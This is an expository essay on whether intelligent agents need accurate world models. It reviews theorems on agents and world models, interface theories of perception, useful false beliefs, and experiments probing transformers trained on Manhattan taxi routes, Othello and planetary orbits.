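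No such list could cover the full range of goals. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals of depth n grows roughly as 2 to the power of 2^(n × states × actions). For the courier, this is 2 to the power of 2^100 even at depth 1. An agent that fits inside the universe and does well at all of them must therefore calculate its choices from something much more compact than a list. A world model that the agent consults is an obvious candidate, so it is plausible that real agents with very broad competence use one. But this conclusion depends on a limit on the agent's size, which is not among the theorem's assumptions, and nobody has shown that a world model is the only compact way to produce the right choices.

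Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it uses a model. Richens and colleagues explain that a common method is to find internal states that correspond to features of the environment, change them, and check whether the agent then acts as if the environment had changed. Suppose someone altered the courier's internal record so that a street appeared unreliable, and the courier then avoided that street on every relevant trip. This would be good evidence that the record guides the courier's choices, whereas being able to calculate the street's reliability from those choices would not be.

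The theorem implies that if model-free training ever produces a sufficiently general agent, the agent's policy will encode a model, even though no engineer put one there. It does not show that model-free training must fail, although the paper's phrase "no model-free path to general agents" suggests that it does.

### The questioner's terms

The questioner can read the recovered model because she chose its terms. She asks about junctions and moves, so she gets a table of junctions and moves. She would get the same table from a courier that worked in concepts unknown to humans, as long as it understood the goals and did well at them. The table would correctly translate some of that courier's predictions, but it would not show which concepts the courier uses.

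Richens and colleagues offer a variant that concerns the agent's own beliefs. It assumes that the agent has a world model and acts nearly as well as possible according to it. Asking the same questions then recovers that model, even if it is false. This variant cannot support claim 1, because it assumes that the agent has a model. Its output is also a table in the questioner's terms.

This limits one use that Richens and colleagues suggest for their method, extracting knowledge from AI systems that understand their environment better than their supervisors do. The method could reveal that a system has more accurate probabilities than its supervisors for events they can describe. But supervisors cannot set a goal about a quantity they have never thought of, so the table would omit anything the system knows about such quantities.

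## When a false model serves better than a true one

Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that an agent that is good at achieving many multi-step goals contains a roughly accurate model. Claim 2 is that intelligence requires accuracy in general. Accuracy can help an animal survive, since a rabbit that mistakes foxes for bushes won't live long. But natural selection favors accuracy only insofar as it helps survival, and a simple, false model sometimes predicts better than a more detailed one.

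### Perception as an interface

The American cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that perception hides the world instead of depicting it, and compares it to a computer desktop. A user can open or delete a file by clicking on a blue icon, although the file itself is neither blue nor located where the icon appears on the screen. Seeing the computer's circuits would only get in the user's way. According to Hoffman's interface theory, physical objects, and even space and time, are icons of this kind, which evolved because they guide useful actions. In a reply to a critic, published in the Leiter Reports blog post *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), Hoffman adds that percepts don't represent usefulness truthfully either, and only have to help organisms produce more offspring than their competitors.

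His argument relies on payoffs that peak at an intermediate amount of something. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, illustrate this with a frog whose eggs hatch only in water that is neither too fresh nor too salty. Suppose there are five equally common salt levels, at which 0, 6, 9, 6 and 0 eggs hatch, from freshest to saltiest. The frog can distinguish only two kinds of water and always chooses between two randomly selected pools.

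A frog with only two percepts for five salt levels averages at most 5.0 hatched eggs if its percepts preserve the order of the levels. It reaches that maximum by separating one extreme level from the other four. A frog that sees levels 2, 3 and 4 as one kind of water and levels 1 and 5 as the other averages 5.9, even though it can't tell the freshest pool from the saltiest. This advantage depends on having too few percepts, because a frog that could distinguish all five levels, and knew which ones suited its eggs, would average 6.1.

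### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, a preprint that Hoffman co-wrote, claim to prove that truthful perception usually loses. They consider a creature that chooses between sensory signals. Several states of the world could have caused each signal, and the creature knows how probable each state is and what it would pay. Two strategies compete:

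- Truth: the creature works out the most probable state behind each signal and chooses the signal whose most probable state pays best.
- Fitness-Only: the creature works out the average payoff of each signal, F(x) = Σ f(w) P(w | x), and chooses the signal with the highest average. Here f(w) is the payoff of state w, and P(w | x) is its probability given signal x.

Their worked example has three foods and two signals:

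| Food | Payoff | Probability given signal 1 | Probability given signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| B | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| C | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

A Truth creature takes signal 1 to mean food B and signal 2 to mean food C. It prefers B, so it chooses signal 1 and gets 5 on average. A Fitness-Only creature chooses signal 2 and gets 6.6, because food A is more likely with that signal.

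Under the theorem, if there are n possible percepts and the payoffs and prior probabilities are random, Fitness-Only drives Truth to extinction with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). That is 50 per cent for 5 percepts and 98 per cent for 101. Prakash and colleagues derive this bound by counting the ways the two strategies' top-ranked signals can be paired and treating all pairings as equally likely. But the strategies use the same payoffs and probabilities, so they will nearly always agree where each signal nearly always has a single cause. The bound is therefore a poor guide to how often truthful perception would lose in nature.

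A more serious difficulty is that a Fitness-Only creature also relies on knowledge of the world. It needs the probability of every state given every signal, whereas a Truth creature keeps only the most probable state. A forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain is no less truthful than one who says "dry". Fitness-Only creatures use the ordinary expected-utility reasoning that Savage described, and the example shows only that it is unwise to act on one's best guess alone.

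Prakash and colleagues say they gave both strategies the same framework so that the two could compete directly. They reject the idea that perception infers states of the objective world, and think it makes inferences within a space of representations that need not resemble the world at all. The journal version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), makes the result explicitly conditional on the assumption that perception does infer such states. Read this way, the theorem is an objection to one theory of perception, and the interface theory still needs separate support.

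### Creatures with many goals

The frog also has to eat. If the best fly larvae live in fresh water, a frog that can't tell the freshest pool from the saltiest will often go hungry. Berke and colleagues simulated evolution to test the effect of extra goals, each represented by a payoff function. Their creatures saw each of 11 amounts of a resource as either red or green. Their perception counted as truthful if the amounts they saw as red were all higher, or all lower, than those they saw as green. In each simulation, 1,000 creatures competed over 1,500 generations. With one payoff function, truthful perception became the most common kind in only 8 per cent of the simulations. With 200 it did so in most of them, and with 2,000 in 97 per cent. Two were enough if they hardly overlapped, in which case truthful perception became the most common kind every time.

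Martínez's *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* reaches a similar result by calculation. When a single payoff peaks at an intermediate value, the best interface strategy in his model scores 0.67 and the best truthful one 0.48. He then adds a second source of information, as when bark beetles judge a tree by both its smell and the colour of its bark. A faint smell is now best if the bark is dark, and a strong one if it is light. The truthful strategy scores 0.66 in this case and the best interface strategy 0.44. The strength of the smell is useful only in combination with the colour, so the beetle does best if its sense of smell registers the strength accurately and a later stage combines the two.

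Both results assume that a creature's perception stays the same when its goals change. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists dispute this. If salty water tasted different to a hungry frog than to one about to lay eggs, the frog could have a separate interface for each goal. The simulations also set a low standard of truth, which a frog could meet by distinguishing only "saltier" from "fresher". The simulations support the view that having many goals favours perception that ranks things in their true order, but Berke and colleagues go further when they conclude that humans "perceive the world as it is".

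In 2012, Hoffman and his colleague Manish Singh saw no principled reason why more goals should make perception more truthful, but they left the question open until someone built detailed models. Prakash and colleagues later argued that their theorem also covers changing payoffs, because both strategies face the same payoffs at any given moment. However, a Fitness-Only creature can work out new averages only if it has kept the probabilities of the states of the world. If it has stored only the old averages, it is like a courier whose learned values still lead to the hospital when the parcel is for the railway station. Changing goals therefore make information about the world more valuable, much as the critics say.

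Prakash, Fields and colleagues give another argument for Hoffman's side in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*. As the number of possible states of the world grows, the share of payoff functions that preserve some structure in the world, such as an order from less to more, approaches zero. But the functions counted include those that jump wildly between neighbouring states. Berke and colleagues point out that if similar amounts of salt had unrelated payoffs, perceiving salt would be useless.

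### Why less information can predict better

Learning from limited experience gives a different reason to prefer a false model. Suppose a model learns from a random sample and then predicts a new case. On average,

squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is randomness in the new case that no model can predict. A flexible model usually has little bias but high variance, because it fits chance patterns in the sample as well as real ones.

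The robot courier has 80 moves other than waiting. Suppose half of them succeed 85 per cent of the time and half 95 per cent, and the courier has tried each one five times. If it estimates each move's chance of success separately, its estimates are unbiased but have an average variance of 0.0175. If it assumes, falsely, that all moves are equally reliable, it can combine all 400 attempts into one estimate. That estimate is off by about 0.05 for every move, a squared bias of 0.0025, but its variance is only 0.0002. The false assumption therefore reduces the squared error from 0.0175 to 0.0027, excluding noise, which is the same in both cases. The separate estimates become more accurate only after about 35 attempts per move.

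The false model predicts better on average, but it is worse for choosing between an 85 per cent move and a 95 per cent move. A courier using it has no reason to prefer either, while a courier with separate estimates picks the better one 68 per cent of the time, even after only five attempts at each.

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton applied the same analysis to human judgement in "Homo Heuristicus" (2009). They discuss a simple rule called take-the-best. A person using it to decide which of two cities has more inhabitants checks one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first that favours one city. For example, if only one city is a capital, she chooses it and ignores everything else. Researchers compared the rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on 20 problems ranging from city populations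 to school drop-out rates. Regression fitted the data it had learned from slightly better, with 77 per cent correct answers against 75. On new data take-the-best did better, with 71 per cent against 68, although it used only 2.4 clues on average and regression used 7.7.

A gap of three percentage points is modest, and it can disappear with larger samples or better statistical methods. A false model can be preferable when data are scarce, so a mind with far more experience than a human's has less need for such shortcuts, at least where the world stays the same long enough for the experience to remain relevant.

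### Errors that leave decisions unchanged

A model may also contain errors that never matter. Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave this idea a precise form in "The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" (2020). For each goal, let v(s′) be the value of being in state s′, meaning the future reward an agent can expect from there. A model that predicts immediate rewards correctly is value equivalent to the real environment if, for every policy and every list of values in a chosen set, it gives the right average value for the next state. For a single action a in state s, this means

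Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

For hospital deliveries, the courier's unreliable move north from junction 7 is worth as much as a move that always leads to a junction worth 0.79. If junction 14 is worth 0.79, a model in which going north always leads there is value equivalent for that goal. The model is wrong about where the street goes and how often the move fails, but these errors don't make hospital deliveries any worse.

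If the parcel is instead for the railway station, junction 12 is worth 0.55, junction 7 is worth 0.60 and junction 14 is worth 0.90. Going north leads to junction 12 nine times out of ten and to junction 7 otherwise, so its true average value is 0.56. The false model gives 0.90, so the courier may set off in the wrong direction. Each new destination adds an equation that the 20 probabilities in the row must satisfy. With 20 destinations whose lists of values are linearly independent, meaning that no list is a weighted sum of the others, only the true row satisfies every equation. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that as the set of policies and values grows, fewer models remain value equivalent, until only the true one is left.

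A program can perform very well with an incomplete model of this kind. DeepMind's MuZero matched the best existing program at Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese board game) by planning with a model trained to predict only rewards, values and its own choice of moves. Training did not require the model to reproduce the position of the pieces. A planner can therefore do without a detailed picture of its surroundings, but it still needs correct predictions about what affects its success.

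### False theories in science

Scientists rely on false models too. In the second century AD the astronomer Claudius Ptolemy described each planet as moving on a small circle whose centre moved on a larger circle around a stationary Earth. His system usually gave the planets' positions to within a few degrees, and astronomers used it for about 1,400 years. But it was wrong about what the planets orbit, and this led to some false predictions. In Ptolemy's usual arrangement Venus is always closer to the Earth than the Sun is, so it should never look almost full. In 1610 Galileo saw an almost full Venus through his telescope.

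Newton's mechanics works over a much wider range. At 30 kilometres per second, the speed of the Earth in its orbit, an object's momentum exceeds Newton's figure by only about five parts in a billion. At half the speed of light, the difference is 15 per cent. Newton's theory also does not explain a slow turning of Mercury's orbit, about a hundredth of a degree per century, which Einstein's general relativity does explain.

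Physicists also make assumptions they know to be false, such as that a surface has no friction, a practice called idealisation. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that such "felicitous falsehoods" can improve understanding by drawing attention to features that the real thing shares with the model. But an engineer who uses Newton's equations to design a bridge also knows that they fail near the speed of light, and this accurate knowledge is part of why the false theory is safe to use. Astronomers who believed Ptolemy's system was literally true did not know its limits in advance, and could discover them only when a prediction failed.

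### Beliefs that help by being false

In the cases so far, a creature tolerates error because accuracy takes a lot of resources or makes no difference. In "The Evolution of Misbelief" (2009), the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett looked instead for false beliefs that natural selection favoured because the beliefs themselves helped people. They excluded delusions, which result from a breakdown, and ordinary mistakes made as a side effect of a useful mental system that needs few resources.

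McKay and Dennett doubt that excessive caution demonstrates useful false beliefs, since selection could have produced cautious behaviour without them. Suppose a rustle in the grass is a predator 2 per cent of the time, fleeing uses one unit of energy, and an animal that fails to flee from a predator loses 100. The animal should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 per cent. If it believes every rustle is a predator, it will do the right thing, although its belief is false 49 times out of 50. But an animal that correctly believes the chance is 2 per cent, and acts on it, will flee just as often.

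There is a similar example from perception. In another discussion on Leiter Reports (2019), a commenter recalls the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's imaginary prey animal, which sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away and survives because it runs sooner. An animal that saw the distance correctly and kept a wider margin of safety would survive too, and it would be better at judging whether it could jump a 20-foot ditch.

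McKay and Dennett conclude that the best candidates for false beliefs that natural selection has favoured for their effects are positive illusions, which are mildly inflated views of one's own abilities and prospects or of people one loves. If McKay and Dennett are right, selection has favoured some false beliefs, but only on a narrow range of subjects. They expect most human beliefs about the everyday world to be true, because true beliefs are generally more useful.

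### Plantinga's argument and Ramsey's answer

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga denied that evolution justifies such confidence. He developed his argument from 1993 onwards, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favours behaviour that helps creatures survive and reproduce. It affects beliefs only through the behaviour they cause.
2. Many combinations of belief and desire cause the same behaviour, and in many of them the belief is false.
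3. If humans evolved without guidance, the probability that their beliefs are mostly true is therefore low or impossible to estimate.
4. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to doubt all her beliefs, including her belief in unguided evolution.

Plantinga was arguing against naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. He thought that human faculties are reliable but that only a believer in God is entitled to say so.

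He supported the second premise with a prehistoric man called Paul, who runs away from a tiger. Paul may want to stroke the tiger and believe that running away is the best way to do it. But a false belief that produces the right behaviour for one goal usually produces the wrong behaviour for another. If Paul believes the same about his children, he will run away whenever he wants to hug them. If the belief applies only to tigers, he must have another odd belief or desire that makes him keep his children away from them. Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober added in 1998 that counting possible combinations of belief and desire proves little, because selection can act only on variants that actually occur in a population.

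Plantinga had a better example, in which Paul believes that everything is a witch. He might think "that witch is dangerous" of a tiger and "this witch has ripe fruit" of a tree. Arguably all these beliefs are false because there are no witches, yet Paul would behave sensibly whatever his goals. But he would also correctly predict what tigers and trees do. The example therefore shows that someone can succeed with false beliefs, but leaves open whether they need correct predictions to do so.

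An older idea from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey challenges Plantinga's second premise more directly. In "Facts and Propositions" (1927), Ramsey discussed a chicken that avoids a kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. He suggested that one could call this behaviour a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, because avoiding them is useful exactly when they are poisonous. Jamie Whyte developed the idea in 1990. On his account, a belief is true under whatever condition guarantees that the actions it causes will satisfy the creature's desires, whatever those desires are. If a state in Paul makes him flee from tigers, guard his children from them and warn his friends about them, those actions succeed when tigers are dangerous. On Whyte's account, the state is therefore the belief that tigers are dangerous, so Plantinga cannot give it some other content.

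Ramsey's idea ties truth closely to success by using success to decide what a creature believes. If we accept it, claim 2 is partly true by definition. The idea also links truth to success only for beliefs that guide action. A belief about how the universe began could be wildly wrong without causing any action to fail, so evolutionary success gives little reason to trust it.

### What "accurate enough" can mean

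Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, a preprint, proposes a standard of accuracy for perception that one can apply before finding out how well a creature does. For any two states of the world w₁ and w₂, he calculates

σ²(w₁, w₂) = average of (f(w₁) − f(w₂))²

over all the creature's tasks, weighted by their importance, where f is the payoff in each task. If the frog only lays eggs, the freshest and saltiest pools both pay 0, so σ² is 0. If it spends half its time looking for larvae, which pay 9 in the freshest pool and 0 in the saltiest, σ² is (0² + 9²)/2 = 40.5. Dalla Riva proves that, given enough percepts, the best fixed perception keeps apart every pair of states for which σ² is above zero and can merge the others at no cost. Hoffman's frog is the special case with one task. As the tasks become more varied, the number of distinctions the frog needs can rise but never fall.

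This settles which differences a creature must register, but not how precise its estimates have to be. In a choice between two options, each estimate can be off by up to half the gap between them. If two routes succeed 90 and 60 per cent of the time, a courier whose estimates are each off by less than 15 percentage points will always choose the better one. Over a long plan the tolerance shrinks, because errors multiply. Suppose each of ten streets is clear 88 per cent of the time and the courier thinks it is 90. It will put the chance that all ten are clear at 35 per cent, when it is really 28.

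How much a false belief matters also depends on the stakes. A courier might believe that a bridge never floods when it floods on one crossing in a hundred. If the loss from a flood is 50 times what the bridge saves, the courier is still right to cross. If the loss is 200 times the saving, the courier should take another route, and the same small error becomes serious because it leads to the wrong choice.

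All these limits depend on a list of goals. Such a list is easy to write for a frog that lays eggs and eats larvae, but not for a general intelligence, which may take on goals that nobody anticipated. An error that is harmless today may prevent it from achieving a later goal, so it has reason to keep its predictions more accurate than its present goals require. It has no similar reason to believe the correct explanation for them unless that explanation would change a prediction.

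## Trained networks that predict well without a coherent model

A system trained for one task needs accurate predictions less than a general intelligence does. Researchers can train such a system until it performs that task almost perfectly, then check how accurate its model is. In several experiments, the model was or seemed to be badly wrong.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to give directions in Manhattan. The researchers represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, and each taxi ride as a list containing an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. The networks were transformers, the design behind today's language models, and were trained only to predict the next direction in a list, without being given a map.

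One network learned from shortest routes. Given two points it had not seen paired in training, it found the shortest route between them 97 per cent of the time. A second learned from "noisy" shortest routes, calculated after randomly changing the length of each street to imitate traffic. A third learned from random walks, in which the taxi wandered.

All three networks passed the usual tests of whether they had learned the street plan. Nearly 100 per cent of the directions they rated most likely were legal, meaning that a street led that way. Vafa and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple program that reads information from a network's internal state. It identified the taxi's current intersection in at least 91 per cent of cases.

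However, legal moves can be weak evidence of a coherent model. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it keeps no record of the board. The researchers therefore devised two stricter tests based on whole sequences of moves.

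The compression test uses two partial taxi routes that reach the same intersection and are heading for the same destination, so the same continuations are possible after both. The network passes if it accepts the same continuations after each route. It accepts a continuation if it gives every direction in it a probability above 1 per cent.

The distinction test uses pairs of routes that end in different situations, so some continuations are possible after one route but not the other. The test measures how many of these differences the network detects.

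Vafa and colleagues also introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal direction that still left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10 | 20 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
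| Noisy shortest | 5 | 24 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 50 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 |

A single detour usually seems to have been enough to make the shortest-route network fail. Its training rides averaged about 38 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of rides would include at least one, and roughly the same share failed.

The networks also differed in how much training data they had. The first trained on 2.9 million rides, the second on 31 million and the third on 91 million. But the second did no better than the first, even though it had ten times as many rides and was about 17 times as large. The variety of the routes seems to have mattered more than their number.

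Finally, Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their method used real streets unless a route made that impossible. The map still contained streets that were labelled north-west but ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true map.

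### Looking inside the networks

That conclusion was partly wrong. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal state of the random-walk network and found an accurate map. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell with at least 90 per cent accuracy when the taxi was there. They could also correctly work out the next intersection for 89 per cent of the moves they tested. The network therefore has most of a world model in the strict sense, which includes the effects of actions.

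The network also uses this map. In 200 trials, Beckmann and colleagues altered its internal record so that the taxi appeared to be at a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93 per cent of the trials, the network then chose the move that would have reached the destination from the false position, which it never did without the alteration.

The network's errors came from losing track of the current intersection. It stores the codes for more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its internal space, so the codes overlap. Late in a long ride, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the code for another can override it. The network may then choose a move that is legal only at that other intersection. Such situations were rare in training but much more common in the rides used to draw the impossible map, which typically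 began 32 moves from the destination instead of 9. Vafa and colleagues had compared the network with one that makes errors at random, but its actual errors were concentrated in these situations.

Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent and the compression score from 52 to 69 per cent. A poor compression score can therefore result from unreliable use of a good map.

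In the shortest-route network, by contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections from its internal state, and could predict where a move would lead only 23.5 per cent of the time. The earlier probe's 91 per cent was an average over cases, so frequently visited intersections could raise it. The network did have an internal compass pointing towards the destination. When they turned this compass, the taxi typically followed the new direction to within about 26 degrees. The compass and a fragmentary map were apparently enough for the network to find the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

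### The board inside an Othello network

Research on the board game Othello had already shown that a network can form an internal representation without being given one. In "Emergent World Representations" (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They could read the board position from the network's internal state. When they altered this internal board, the network's predictions changed to match the new position, even if no legal game could have produced it. Later that year, Neel Nanda and two colleagues found that a simpler probe worked if it classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

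A network that keeps a correct record of the current Othello board must also contain information about what moves do, because a move can turn over many of the opponent's discs.

Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two of Li's networks. The one trained on artificially generated games did well on compression and distinction, and it produced nearly perfect games despite detours. The one trained on championship games failed both tests and broke down as soon as detours began. In Othello as in Manhattan, the network that learned from skilled examples recovered less of the structure. Expert players and efficient drivers avoid most possible positions, so records of their games and routes contain little information about those positions.

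A network doesn't need a single tidy procedure to represent the board accurately, either. Researchers reported in 2024 that an Othello network relied on a "bag of heuristics", or many rules of thumb. This resembles the patchwork of local rules proposed as an alternative to a coherent model, but here the rules can together produce a largely correct board.

### Accurate orbits and false laws of gravity

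Even a network with a correct model of the world may not use it when learning something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this, the inductive bias probe, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of guess it tends to make when it has seen only a few examples and must guess about other cases.

In the simplest version, a walker on a line with five positions moves left, moves right or stays put. The network first learns to predict legal moves. The researchers then randomly label each position 0 or 1, train the network further on 100 labelled walks and have it label new ones. If it has learned to represent walks by position, it should give the same label to any two walks that end in the same place. When the researchers repeat the experiment with other random labels, walks that end in different places should often get different labels.

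After 100 repetitions, the network gets a score for each of these properties, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative guess. A transformer whose preferred moves were always legal scored 0.48 for treating identical positions alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. In Othello, the scores were 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same tasks, so training on Othello had not improved the scores.

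Learning random labels for whole boards is an artificial task, but networks that scored better on the probe also tended to do better at learning natural facts about the board, such as which player had more discs. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group together different boards that allowed the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues later found similar grouping in the Manhattan network, where it was useful because the network's next move was still legal if it confused two intersections with the same exits.

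In the best-known part of the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted later positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. But after further training on small sets of examples that depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

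They then trained it to predict the strength of the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. According to Newton's law of gravity,

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to find the law implied by the network's predictions. In five samples of solar systems, it found five different laws. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes the force independent of both the distance and one of the masses. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

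A light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass, and the force depends on that mass, so the network may have had no way to learn the law. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two points from each test orbit, with the correct force, in the further training. In another experiment, they used pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions are more informative, but the resulting law was still wrong.

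Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were adjacent, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks plain numbers and added small errors to the training data, which taught the networks to correct their own mistakes.

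What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they received. A network given only the last two positions, which are enough to predict the next one under Newton's laws, encoded the force almost exactly in its internal state (R² of about 0.999). A network given 100 positions instead encoded the shape and size of the planet's elliptical orbit, the kind of description Johannes Kepler gave decades before Newton. This second network predicted better over long periods because its method was less sensitive to small errors.

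Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that represents forces could handle situations very different from those it was trained on, but they did not test this. They showed that a probe could find the forces, but not that the network used them. Their results do show that a network can predict accurately using a correct description that leaves out the underlying law.

### What the failures imply for claim 2

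The shortest-route network is a counterexample to one version of claim 2. Its version of Manhattan has about 21 million possible pairs of origin and destination, and it handled new pairs almost perfectly with most of the map missing. Reliable success at a demanding task therefore doesn't require an accurate model. But every ride was the same kind of task under the same conditions, and the network failed once the taxi left its route. It was not very intelligent by the working definition, which is success at many goals in many circumstances. Its success also doesn't conflict with the many-goals theorem, which concerns agents competent at a much wider range of tasks.

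The random-walk network had the better map and coped with detours, which fits claim 2. However, a taxi that wanders in training gets constant practice in unusual places, and this practice, rather than the map, might explain its success. Beckmann and colleagues' interventions provide better evidence because they involved no further practice. In a harsher version of the detour test, strengthening the signal for the correct intersection raised the success rate from 63 to 72 per cent, so accurate information about the taxi's location accounted for at least some of the success.

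The orbit network is a weaker counterexample, because its predictions about positions were correct. If claim 2 requires only correct predictions on the questions a system normally faces, this network satisfied it. It lacked the right explanation, but this caused errors only when the questions changed from positions to forces.

Incoherence made these small networks perform badly even when the new task was close to the old one, but the experiments do not prove that every incoherent system would fail so easily. A much larger patchwork of local rules might handle detours, closed streets and new vehicles, and fail only in circumstances that nobody had tried.

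### Larger and newer systems

Large language models have shown similar inconsistencies. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them puzzles about three people in three seats, with clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left exactly the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 accepted the same further statements after both only 21 per cent of the time. The best model on this test, the 110-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5, scored 53 per cent.

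Those models are now old, but making a network larger does not reliably fix the problem by itself. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, a smaller random-walk network lost its place a third as often as the large one. Another small network, which also learned to predict its own next internal state, lost its place a sixth as often as the large one and had the best record of where streets led.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) had five language models write explicit world models that a computer could run. On open-ended situations, all 27 attempts by Claude Opus 5 and all 27 by GPT-5.6 Sol ran successfully, compared with 16 or 17 for each of the other three. But a world model that runs may still be inaccurate. Of 134 valid models of games, only 28 matched the reference version exactly, and the rest differed mostly because the language models had added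 structure. Some mismatches may be harmless, since the paper notes that a situation can have several reasonable descriptions. The world models that the systems wrote may also differ from whatever guides their ordinary answers.

*World Agent* (2026) tested eight language models on keeping a simulated world running. The models had to turn the events of a story into correct changes in that world and predict from incomplete information how it would develop. Their scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure, and every model was worst at checking causal relations. Newer systems can therefore still struggle to maintain a consistent picture of a world, although the test does not show how much of the difficulty comes from missing knowledge rather than from failing to apply it.

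Giving an AI system an accurate model of its environment does not necessarily improve its performance. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine AI models try out actions in a simulator before taking them. The models played two grid games, moved through rooms and handled objects with a robot arm. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct. Six of the nine models had a lower average success rate with the simulator than without it, and one had the same rate. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved, by one and two percentage points respectively.

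Some models rarely used the simulator. GPT-5 consulted it in about 21 per cent of tasks, while Llama 4 Maverick consulted it in almost all of them, and its performance still fell from 35 to 27 per cent. Models that consulted it often tended to plan repeatedly without making progress. Frequent use was also associated with failure, though this may be partly because harder tasks prompt more simulation. But when Qian and colleagues forced the models to simulate before acting, average performance fell on every task.

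An accurate model is therefore not enough for competence, because a system also has to consult it at the right times and use the answer well. The GPT-5 results suggest that more capable systems may be better at this. GPT-5 improved most in the two grid games, from 77 to 89 per cent in one and from 6 to 14 per cent in the other. In both games a single wrong move can make success impossible, so looking ahead is useful.

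## What an intelligent system must know about itself

The AI models that Qian and colleagues tested had a perfect simulator but often consulted it at the wrong times. To use it well, a model has to judge when its own guess is good enough, which is knowledge about itself and not about the task. Claim 3 is that every intelligent system needs a world model that includes the system itself. It could mean any of at least five kinds of self-knowledge, which the robot courier can illustrate:

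- Its body: how wide it is and how each wheel responds.
- Its abilities: how far it can travel on one charge, and how often its estimates are right.
- Its place in the world: that it is one of the machines in the town, and that a lorry could crush it.
- Its future choices: which way it will turn tomorrow if the bridge is shut.
- Its reasoning: how it arrived at its choice of route.

A system can have some kinds of self-knowledge without others. A tennis player may know exactly where her racket is but have no idea how she decides when to swing.

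### A robot that worked out its own shape

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that had to discover how its parts were connected. It had eight motorised joints and could sense how far its body tilted. It began with a random movement and generated 15 models of its body that might explain the readings. It then looked for a movement for which the models predicted different results, made that movement and used the readings to improve the models. After 16 movements it used the most accurate model to simulate ways of walking.

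The robot found the correct arrangement of parts in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 or 8 for two versions that chose their movements at random. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. Starting from the best earlier model, the robot estimated the new length of the leg, which was 9.7 centimetres, with an average error of 2.2 centimetres, against 4.6 and 5.6 for the versions that moved at random. With its revised model the robot developed a different gait and moved forward again, although not exactly as far as the model predicted.

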